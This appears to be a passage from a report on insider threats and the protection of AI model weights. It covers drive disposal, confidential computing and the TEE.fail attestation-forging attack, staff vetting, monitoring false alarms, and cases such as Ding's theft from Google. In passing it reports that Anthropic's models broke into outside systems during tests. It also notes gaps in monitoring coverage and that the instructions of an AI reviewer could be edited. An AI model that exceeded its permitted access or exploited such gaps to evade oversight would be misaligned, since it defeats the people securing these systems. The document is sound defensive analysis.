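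The cost of storage depends mostly on whether a company keeps the text. In the logger built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a record takes about 512 bytes. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a year of records costs roughly this much:

| Records | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,920 temporary access grants from the earlier example | 1 megabyte | Less than a cent |
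| One record for each of 100 million requests a day | 18.7 terabytes | $370 |
| The full text of answers, at 3 terabytes a day | 1,095 terabytes | $22,000 |

The most useful entries for catching insiders therefore cost almost nothing to store. It makes sense to keep them for several years, even if the company deletes conversations after 30 days. The classifier gap at Anthropic and the sabotage that Tian's former colleagues allege at ByteDance both lasted months, so a 30-day log would no longer have shown who made the first change.

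Someone in Sharp's position might try to shorten that period, but some storage services let a company lock it so that even administrators can only lengthen it. If an engineer accidentally logs a customer's password in readable form, the lock also prevents anyone from removing it for years, so software should check for such data before an entry reaches the locked store.

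## Physical servicing, repair and disposal

A technician can replace a failed drive without logging in to anything, so the access system and the server's logs can look normal while the technician carries a copy of the model out of the building in a bag. A 2-terabyte model fits on one ordinary drive. Carrying that drive to a car takes a few minutes, while copying the model through the 1-megabit cap in the earlier example would take 185 days.

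Many of the people who handle a server during its life don't work for the AI developer:

| Stage | Who usually handles the machine | What they could read | What they could add or take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Factory workers, shippers, warehouse staff | Nothing of the developer's, if the machine is new | An altered part, or altered firmware (the low-level software inside a part) |
| Installation | Data-centre technicians, the maker's engineers | Passwords and network details for the set-up | An extra cable or device |
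| Repair | On-site technicians, visiting engineers | Drives; possibly the memory of a running machine | Drives, substitute parts |
| Return to the maker | Shippers, the maker's repair staff | Whatever is still on the part | The part itself |
| Resale or destruction | Movers, recyclers, later buyers | Whatever nobody erased | Drives and backup tapes |

Ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a drive keeps them for years. A server that loads the weights over the network and holds them only in memory therefore exposes much less during a repair than one that keeps a copy on its drive for quick restarts. A developer that wants a local copy can encrypt the drive and keep the key somewhere else.

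### Delivery and installation

A new server holds no model weights, so anyone who tampers with it during delivery must plant something that will work later. The developer's defence is to know exactly which parts should be inside.

Apple checks the servers it builds to answer AI requests from its phones and computers before they receive any user data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the system it introduced in 2024, explains that the company lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. At the data centre, several Apple teams cross-check the machine against independent sources of data while an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid one. Apple's *SOC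 3* (2026) contains management's own assertions about its controls over this process from May 2025 through April 2026.

Few developers build their own servers, but those that buy them can still check the serial numbers in each delivery against the maker's list and open a few machines to compare the boards with those in a reference machine.

A broken seal shows only that somebody has opened the machine, and every legitimate repair breaks the seal. The developer needs a record of who broke each seal, which repair required it, and the number of the replacement seal. Without this record, technicians soon get used to seeing broken seals.

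### Repairs in the server hall

Suppose a drive in server 14 fails at 2 a.m. The work order names the server, the drive's serial number and the technician. His badge opens the hall and the door of that one rack for an hour. He scans the old drive and the new one, then drops the old one into a locked box. The next morning someone from another team checks the box against the night's work orders.

If a company has 10,000 servers with four drives each, and 2% of the drives fail in a year, technicians remove about 800 drives a year, or about two a day. A stolen drive would be easy to miss among these unless the company counts them.

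Racks are worth locking because a locked room gives them little protection from someone already inside. In a shared building, a cage (a locked fence around one customer's racks) keeps out other customers' technicians but not anyone with the key.

An escort has to know what the repair should look like, and many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not. With a parts list, even an escort who can't diagnose a fault can check that one drive went in, one came out and both numbers match the work order. Escorts should also look for added devices. Nobody can watch hundreds of screens closely, so cameras help mainly after something has gone missing. The company should therefore keep the footage until it has accounted for every part.

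Manufacturers often want failed parts returned under warranty. Returning a drive is risky because a broken drive may no longer respond to an erase command, even though a specialist could still read its data. Many manufacturers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives, which seems well worth the extra cost for drives that have held unencrypted weights.

### How confidential computing works

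None of this stops a cloud operator who controls the machine over the network and reads the weights from its memory.

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while it is in use, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the protected area in which the program runs. Even the operating system can't read the memory there, and debugging tools don't work. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of what software it is running.

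Most of an AI model's computation runs on GPUs, which are separate chips from the main processor, so both need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a design that protects both. An Intel processor protects its own memory, the NVIDIA GPUs start in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between them.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how the weights get into such a machine without its operator being able to read them. In outline:

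1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key-release service. It also gives the service a list of hashes for the exact software that may use the weights.
2. The data centre's staff start that software on a protected server. They can copy the encrypted weight files but can't read them.
3. As the software starts, the hardware calculates its hashes and signs the result. The GPU signs a report of its own.
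4. The key-release service verifies the signatures and compares the hashes with its list.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key into the protected area, where the software decrypts the weights. Otherwise the server has only the encrypted files.

If an operations engineer adds code to the inference software that saves the decrypted weights to a drive, the software's hash changes. The service then withholds the decryption key, so the altered program cannot decrypt the weights.

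The engineer could still succeed if she can add the new hash to the approved list, so changes to the list need the same split key or multiple signatures as a software release. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that confidential computing doesn't cover, along with vulnerable inference software inside the protected area.

It still covers a lot. According to the same document, nobody with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data-centre and support staff, should be able to see the weights through normal control of the platform. The developer can therefore cite this control for most of the 280 people in the earlier inventory who could reach the machines without authorization to use the weights, although those people can still switch the machine off.

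### Apple's servers in use

Apple went further and removed remote login and debugging tools, which administrators normally use, from its servers. Only specified, audited logs and measurements can leave the servers. Staff can't bypass these restrictions even during an outage, which removes the risk of emergency access to a running server but presumably makes faults slower to diagnose.

Each server also creates new random encryption keys for its data storage at each restart and doesn't save the old ones, so someone who removes a drive for repair can't read user data from before the restart. Apple publishes the software for inspection and records its hashes in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts requests only for servers whose attested software matches that log.

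Apple assumed that a skilled attacker might still break into a few machines, so only a small group of servers can decrypt each request. The system that picks the group doesn't know who the user is, so the attacker couldn't choose whose requests to read. If there were 10,000 servers and each request went to a group of ten, a single compromised server could decrypt about 0.1% of requests.

This benefit doesn't extend to model weights. Each server, or each group of servers working together, needs the complete model to answer a request, so an attacker who fully compromises one server or group gets the whole model. An AI developer that copies Apple's design therefore protects its users' conversations better than its weights.

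In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, on machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's signature should not be enough. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

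### What is on sale now

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a third generation of the technology, which protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs as one area and runs at up to 98% of normal speed. At that speed, which is the maker's best case, a service that needs 1,000 servers would need about 20 more. Some workloads will run slower. NVIDIA also offers a version in which an AI developer operates and verifies dedicated machines and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the protected area.

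Developers can use the same hardware to put a model on a customer's premises. NVIDIA names Dell and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, as companies that protect model weights this way. If Mistral's early customers had received their model on such machines, the employee who published it would have found it much harder to get a readable copy. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a similar service, but its *Security Model* does not cover attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware.

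Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing to customers who rent their machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon designed its system to prevent all access by its own operators, and that an outside firm has checked this. That supports a commenter's claim to Habryka that Amazon's staff can't see inside customers' machines. But their paper sets out design principles, so it isn't evidence that Claude runs this way at every cloud partner.

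### What TEE.fail showed

All these products assume that nobody interferes physically with the running machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published an attack called TEE.fail that breaks this assumption. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the usual name for the protected area.)

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. The attack worked on recent server processors from Intel and AMD. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that two similar attacks had appeared weeks earlier but worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

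In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues obtained the secret that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations, and could then sign false ones. They ran AI software with no protection, yet it still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. A key-release service that accepted a false attestation would send the key for the weights to a machine whose operator can read everything on it.

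AMD and Intel replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that they are out of scope. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a reply, but its documentation also excludes physical attacks.

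AMD has made an exception before, releasing fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that also needs physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). The TEE.fail weakness is harder to repair because it comes from how the processor encrypts memory. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change this on current processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting such attacks, also concludes that the fix requires new hardware. Servers bought today may therefore keep the weakness for as long as they are in use.

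*TEE Anchor* adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install equipment on the machine. This helps against strangers, but less against technicians, whose job is to open the machines, and not at all against the company that owns the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, points out that AMD's security model treats the operator of the cloud software as untrusted but the physical host as trusted, although the two are usually the same company.

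On this narrow point, the evidence favours Habryka, who argued that people with unrestricted access to hardware tend to get past such protections. A lone technician is in a weaker position than the company that employs him, because he would need control of the operating system as well as the machine. As an inexpensive precaution, no one should have both an administrator login and access to the server hall. An executive who can give orders to both administrators and hall staff could still combine those powers.

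TEE.fail also matters for the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels call for protected areas that include defences against physical attack. Intel and AMD say they don't guarantee that their chips withstand such attacks.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the key-release service could either check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Either check would stop someone who attacks their own processor at home and presents its false statements, but not someone who attacks an approved machine on site, so the locks, escorts and cameras are still necessary.

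### When someone else owns the building

A developer that rents space or machines has to get most physical controls through a contract. It can ask for its own cage, locks and cameras, and for notice before anyone opens one of its racks. It should also reserve the right to inspect without warning and to destroy its drives on site. A large customer may get all of this, but a small one that rents a few machines by the hour will probably get none of it and has to rely on the provider's word and outside audits.

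OpenAI faces this problem in the data centres it plans with foreign governments. In its security statement for that programme, OpenAI promises that no one will gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. The statement describes physical security and hardware-backed protection only in general terms. OpenAI can easily enforce the approval rule for logins, but a building's owner may be able to enter any room without OpenAI's approval.

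The developer can still withhold the decryption key. Servers usually lose power when someone works inside them. If a server shuts down without a work order, the key-release service can refuse to send it the key again until the developer's own inspector has examined the machine. This takes some capacity offline, and an accidental power cut could put a whole site out of service until somebody lifts the block. A sensible rule would treat one unexplained shutdown differently from a thousand simultaneous ones, although an insider might use a real power cut as cover for tampering.

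If the developer can't inspect the machines at all, it may be better to run a less capable model there.

### Morgan Stanley's old drives

The best-documented disposal failure is that of the bank Morgan Stanley, described in *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) by the SEC, the US securities regulator. In 2016 the bank closed two data centres and relied on a moving company, under a 2014 contract, to take the equipment away and arrange for the destruction of the data. The bank settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

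The movers had no experience of destroying data, so they first used a specialist firm that wiped the drives and logged them in a database. Early in the job they dropped that firm and began selling unwiped equipment to another company, which Morgan Stanley had never vetted. The buyer believed the drives had already been wiped, and the movers kept charging Morgan Stanley for wiping.

Morgan Stanley had several chances to notice. It had direct access to the specialist's database, but nobody at the bank was watching when the entries stopped. Nobody reviewed the "certificates of destruction" that the movers sent, which carried another company's letterhead and certified only that the buyer had taken possession. The contract entitled the bank to 60 to 70% of the resale money, which it apparently never asked for or received. In May 2017, two months after learning of problems with the movers' records,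 the bank lowered the movers' risk rating from moderate to low.

Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, nearly a year after the job ended, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data. The movers had handled about 4,900 devices. Many stored no data, but the devices included about 1,000 hard drives in storage arrays. In 2021 the bank recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing.

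The bank also lost track of 42 smaller servers from its branches. These had built-in encryption, but nobody switched it on until 2018. Even then, a manufacturing flaw left the older data unencrypted.

The penalties came to $95 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million, citing poor oversight of the subcontracting and the lack of a proper inventory of the data on the equipment (OCC, 2020). The SEC added a $35 million penalty in 2022, and its *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) put the number of affected customers at about 15 million.

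### Disposing of a server

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Someone trying to recover a leading model's weights might make a great effort, so a quick format is not enough.

The developer should turn on encryption before storing any files on the drive. Destroying the key then makes the whole drive unreadable within seconds, even if the drive has failed, provided that the key was never stored on it. The example of Morgan Stanley's branch servers shows why someone should test the encryption from time to time by removing a drive and trying to read it.

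Each drive also needs its own entry in an inventory, from installation to destruction. In 2017 the same movers took 61 Morgan Stanley servers and supplied one certificate for all of them, although the bank's rules required it to list all 244 drives inside. When the corrected list arrived, its serial numbers didn't match the bank's records, because each drive carried several numbers and the two sides had recorded different ones. By then the drives had been destroyed, so the bank had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that the listed drives were the right ones. A developer can avoid this by sticking its own barcode on each drive when it arrives.

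Drives should be destroyed on site, before they leave the developer's control. One employee scans each drive, and another watches it go into the shredder. Checking only a sample is much weaker. If a contractor keeps ten drives out of 1,000 and the developer checks a random 50, it has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Matching every barcode against the inventory would reveal all ten, as long as the person scanning can't enter numbers by hand.

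If the drives have to leave the site, the developer should choose the contractor itself and forbid subcontracting without its approval. Morgan Stanley's rules required a vendor to destroy backup tapes within 24 hours of receiving them. They also required random sampling and a certificate naming the destruction method. The movers handled about 40,000 tapes, and no batch met these rules. An automatic alert for any tape or drive not destroyed within a day would have gone off almost immediately.

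Morgan Stanley's policy also advised against moving drives from one storage array together without secure transport, because an array spreads its data across several drives and a reader needs most of them in the right order. But the movers took the drives away still in their cabinets. Developers who split a model's weights across drives can take the same precaution, though a thief may need only one complete set of drives.

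A contractor who can resell drives has a reason not to shred them, so it seems safest to ban resale of any drive that has held weights, agent credentials or customers' conversations. If the 800 failed drives in the earlier example could have sold for $50 each, the ban would cost $40,000 a year. Parts that store no data can still go to auction once someone who knows the hardware has confirmed that they store none.

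## Screening and monitoring staff

A company can control who works in its building as well as what technicians carry out of it. Screening means checking people before they get access and again while they have it, and monitoring means watching how they use that access. These safeguards are harder to run well than a lock or an egress limit because nearly everyone they affect is honest.

### From job application to investigation

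A developer hiring an operations engineer to work from home first has to establish that she is who she claims to be. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who got IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that the worker appears to be in the country. A criminal record check on a stolen identity will probably come back clean, so the engineer should collect her laptop and security key in person from somebody who compares her face with her identity documents. The company should also call her former employers on phone numbers it has looked up itself.

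People with more access need deeper checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending against the most capable attackers, sets five levels of access for people. Those at the lowest level get baseline checks. At the top two levels, investigators interview the person and their references and verify what they say. Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected area without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

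In the earlier inventory, the most thorough checks would cover the 60 people authorized to use the weights, plus any of the other 280 who could copy the weights without a technical control stopping them. The cloud provider's staff and vendors' contractors need equivalent checks, though the developer may have to require these by contract.

A check before hiring soon goes out of date. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating it periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. The US government has gone further with staff who hold security clearances. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its measures include continuous vetting, monitoring of activity on all classified networks, and early contact with people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act.

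Conflict-of-interest rules require staff to declare outside jobs, work for competitors and any companies they own. A dishonest employee can leave these out, but a false declaration is easier to prove than a bad intention. The employer can check the declarations of people with sensitive access against public business registers once a year.

Colleagues often notice trouble before any software does, so they need an easy way to report it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three internal channels: an alert system for urgent incidents, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the company's safety commitments. Technicians and contractors need similar channels, since they may be the only people who see what happens in a server hall at night.

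Behavioural monitoring works best when it compares what someone does with what their job requires. If an engineer with no work order opens the store of model weights, a reviewer can check this in a few minutes. A score for how unhappy her messages sound is much harder to check, and more intrusive.

When an engineer's activity looks suspicious, a small team from security, legal and human resources first preserves the records. It can suspend her most dangerous permissions while it investigates, preferably without announcing it to other staff. The team then asks her for an explanation and checks it against other evidence, including her activity in earlier months. If the explanation holds up, the team restores her access and closes the case in writing, so that the false alarm doesn't count against her later.

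### What a government clearance would add

According to Gekker and colleagues, standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and employment history. These checks can't identify someone whose debts make them easy to blackmail, who has problematic contacts with foreign intelligence, or who is vulnerable to coercion.

A US security clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, employment history and social media. Applicants fill in long forms, give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Those who lie can face legal consequences as well as lose the job. A company with cleared staff can also receive classified warnings about who is trying to recruit its employees.

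An AI developer can't obtain government security clearances for its staff on its own. Gekker and colleagues want governments to extend the clearance system to people in sensitive AI jobs, or to offer parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without a formal clearance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes its own five levels as the closest feasible private approximation of that system, and says that developers may still need government involvement.

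The costs are hard to express in money, and Gekker and colleagues give no figure. Companies would need specialist security officers and new legal arrangements. Overly strict vetting can also slow research, make too much depend on a few cleared people, and deter talented applicants. For example, an operations team with six cleared engineers may struggle to staff every night shift. Applicants would also have to disclose their debts and medical treatment, which seems excessive for a job restarting servers unless it gives real access to the model weights.

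Clearances also fail, as when Edward Snowden, who had one, took the NSA's documents. Delaney and colleagues conclude that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. They suggest that developers report every breach of security rules by staff, whether or not anybody meant harm, because a company with few known spies may just be bad at finding them.

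Other warning signs are on the public record, such as the Akhter twins' earlier hacking convictions.

### How Google missed Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the company's chips and the systems that connect them. The case doesn't appear to have involved model weights.

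On paper, Google had most of the safeguards described above. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) lists restricted access to sensitive files, software that monitored certain data transfers, and a ban on outside work related to Google's business. Google also compared employees' badge scans with the locations of their logins.

The indictment gives this sequence of events:

| Date | What Ding allegedly did | Google's response |
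|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account | None; it did not notice |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup | None; he did not disclose it |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own AI company in China | None; he did not disclose it |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched his company to investors in Beijing | None until late December |
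| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account | Detected the uploads and questioned him |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Did not yet find the earlier uploads |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | None reported |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the Beijing pitch, locked his laptop and found the earlier uploads |

Ding's theft went unnoticed for about 19 months after his first upload. He copied material into new documents before uploading it, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

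Google's best chance to catch Ding's earlier uploads came on 8 December, when an investigator asked him about unauthorized uploads that its monitoring had detected. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. Google already had records of the earlier uploads, but nobody seems to have searched them until three weeks later. The Wire China reports that a tip about his activities in Beijing prompted the search.

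The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarizes trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If he resigned on 26 December, he did this after signing the statement that he had no copies left. An investigator who catches one unauthorized upload should search everything else the person has uploaded before accepting a signed assurance.

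The attendance records were wrong too. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports, citing the indictment, that a colleague scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google compared badge scans with logins to catch such mismatches, and the indictment doesn't explain why this failed. The comparison could have missed him if he wasn't logging in from China on those days.

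The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw "no indication at trial" that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, subject to appeal. A month before the ruling, Gekker and colleagues had cited the case as theft for China's benefit to show why AI staff need government vetting.

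On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

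A clearance investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the uploads and the job offer came three years later. A repeat check in 2023 might have found his company or his five months in China, which ended that March.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of a much cruder attempt. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

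*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. The room had no camera when somebody planted the device, but other cameras allegedly showed the engineer, who was not authorized to use the room, nearby almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a similar device in another room.

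These are still allegations. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that the employee entered no plea at his first court appearance and that the FBI was still investigating. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. OpenAI says that it used its own AI models to analyse the device and identify him, and that he planned to plant more. It has dismissed him, and said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI made that statement early in the investigation, so it does not establish that he took nothing.

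Neither this engineer nor Ding was support staff. Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took, as many operations engineers do, and his outside business went undetected because Google relied on him to report it. Searching old records after the first warning sign would be just as useful if a support agent had been copying customers' conversations.

The OpenAI case applies less well to maintenance staff. The engineer allegedly stood out because his job gave him no reason to be near the room, but a technician who repairs televisions or network cables would have had a good excuse. Because maintenance staff often work near sensitive rooms, the company has to compare camera and badge records with work orders.

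### What studies of saboteurs found

The best-known data on insiders' motives come from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service. In *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues examined 49 cases of sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002:

| Finding about the saboteurs | Share |
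|---|---|
| Acted after a specific event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute | 92% |
| Had administrator or other privileged access when hired | 90% |
| Held technical jobs | 86% |
| Wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% |
| Had behaved in a way that caused concern at work | 80% |
| Had already left the organization | 59% |
| Still had authorized access at the time of the attack | 43% |
| Had been arrested before | 30% |

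Operations staff fit this profile better than most employees because they hold technical jobs with privileged access. The last row also supports the complaint about commercial checks, since about 70% of these saboteurs had no previous arrest for a check to find.

People who steal for money fit a different profile. A companion study of banks and financial firms, published in 2004, covered 23 incidents involving 26 insiders over the same years. Financial gain motivated 81% of the insiders, and only 23% held technical jobs. A labelling contractor who sells a login probably has more in common with this group than with the angry administrators.

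Motives in the AI cases also vary. Muneeb Akhter deleted databases minutes after his dismissal, and ByteDance alleges that its intern was unhappy about how his team shared resources. Ding apparently had no grievance and wanted to build a company, so a programme designed only to find angry employees would have missed him.

These samples are small, more than twenty years old, and limited to insiders whose attacks came to light. They don't show how common sabotage is, or how many honest people have the same warning signs. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, three of whom will do serious harm this year. If those three and 150 honest colleagues all have a serious dispute at work, only about 2% of the people with disputes will do serious harm. That is about twenty times the rate in the whole company, so it makes sense to check quickly that all 153 have no more access than they need, but it doesn't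 justify treating any of them as a suspect.

### Thirty false alarms for three wrongdoers

Automated detection has the same problem. Software that caught 90% of wrongdoers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people would be performing very well. Among the same 3,000 staff, it would flag an average of 2.7 of the three wrongdoers, along with about 30 of the 2,997 honest people. Each flagged person would therefore have about an 8% chance of being a wrongdoer.

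| Catch rate | Honest people flagged | Wrongdoers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.0 | 30 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 3 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 3 | 38% |

Catching more wrongdoers hardly raises the share of flags that are correct, because the honest majority sets off nearly all the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate raises that share far more, but it may also make the detector miss more wrongdoers, as in the last row.

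These figures are for a single pass. If the software reviews everyone weekly and its mistakes fall on random people each time, it produces about 1,560 false alarms a year, and an honest employee has a 41% chance of at least one. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as engineers who work odd hours or often travel abroad, which would mean less work for investigators but be much worse for those employees.

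A second check can remove most false alarms if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose investigators compare each flag with work orders, and this clears 90% of the innocent people and wrongly clears 10% of the guilty ones. Of the 33 people flagged, about three innocent people and 2.4 guilty ones remain. Investigators can reasonably interview five or six people, but if they had to interview all 33, rumours would spread quickly.

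Monitoring only people with sensitive access also reduces the work. Among 300 such people, the detector would flag about three honest ones. But if wrongdoers are as rare in this group as elsewhere, each flag still has an 8% chance of being right.

The company can measure its false-alarm rate fairly easily, because almost everyone it flags turns out to be honest. It usually knows of too few wrongdoers to measure its catch rate. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2026) name scarce data as a particular difficulty in detecting insiders at nuclear sites. They think AI could watch around the clock and find patterns that people miss, but warn that the monitoring system is also a new target for attackers and that somebody could misuse it.

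### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic plans to have central records by 1 January 2027 as part of an unusually broad monitoring goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. AI would check the records for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic's reasons include preventing theft and sabotage and making sure that no person or AI has manipulated its models' training.

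A central record could have helped in a case like Ding's, because the uploads, travel and badge scans would have looked more suspicious together. It also puts people and AI agents under the same review, which is sensible while some agents still share an engineer's login.

Anthropic's public updates up to 19 October 2026 report no progress on this goal, although they mark several others as complete. But after its models broke into outside systems during tests, the company expanded offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

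ai.rud.is, citing the August Risk Report, reported that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. An insider who knew which clusters were exempt could work there to avoid monitoring. The goal also refers to development work, so its coverage of support staff and a cloud partner's technicians is unclear.

Reading the records will be a large job. Anthropic's supervisor for coding agents was already raising about 10,000 flags a week in February, and monitoring more kinds of activity would probably increase that number. Anyone who can edit the instructions of the AI that reads the records could also tell it to ignore one person.

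### Privacy, trust and people who speak up

A system that records everything staff do at work will also record that an engineer is looking for another job, seeing a doctor or organizing a union. The company can limit the harm by monitoring only work systems, keeping private messages out of the central record, and telling staff what it collects. Reviewers can see a code instead of a name until they have a reason to investigate. Anthropic gives all its full-time employees the unredacted version of its safety goals, so they can at least read what it plans, but contractors apparently can't.

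Whistleblowers are harder to protect because their behaviour can look the same as a thief's. Someone who opens files about a safety failure, copies a few and contacts an outsider would trigger almost any sensible monitoring system.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how staff monitoring can go wrong, or at least look wrong. On 9 October 2026, the day the FBI arrested the engineer in the recording case, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

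The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how people had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

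Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules about what staff may send to an evaluator, and a safety researcher could break them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may decide that reporting a problem is too risky. That would also weaken security, because tips exposed Ding's business and the stolen key at Anthropic after monitoring had missed them for months or weeks.

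Written rules would prevent some of these disputes by listing, for each outside evaluator, what staff may share, which channel to use, and whom to ask when in doubt. Contact that follows these rules should not raise an alarm. If the monitoring flags contact with a regulator, a journalist or an evaluator, someone outside the employee's management chain should review it before any manager finds out. Any dismissal that follows should also need the reviewer's approval.

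Anonymous reports and visits to the reporting page both need to stay out of the central record. Otherwise an administrator could work out who sent a report by checking who visited the page around that time. To prevent this, an outside organization can run the channel on its own servers, and staff can reach it from a phone that the company doesn't manage.

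## Testing the controls and judging the result

Morgan Stanley had detailed rules for destroying backup tapes, but none of the batches its movers handled met those rules. A written policy shows what a company intends, so an assessor also needs to see how people do the work. The assessor may be an employee, an outside auditor or a large customer.

Some of that evidence is in records, and some comes from testing the controls directly. Direct tests need written permission from someone with authority over the system, and from the cloud provider or vendor if a test touches their equipment. The tests should use test accounts and dummy files, and someone who can stop them should be on call.

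| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample real access grants | Every grant matches a job, and every login matches a grant | A login that no grant explains |
| Submit a harmless request that should be refused | The software or the approver refuses it, and somebody asks the requester about it | Approval, or a refusal that nobody follows up |
| Delete a test log entry | The system blocks the deletion, or an alarm names the missing entry | No alarm, or one that reaches only the person who deleted the entry |
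| Trace a retired drive | A record of every step, ending with the destruction of that particular drive | A gap, or a certificate for a batch that doesn't list its drives |
| Time a revocation | Every login, key, badge and open session stops working within the company's limit | Any one of them still works |
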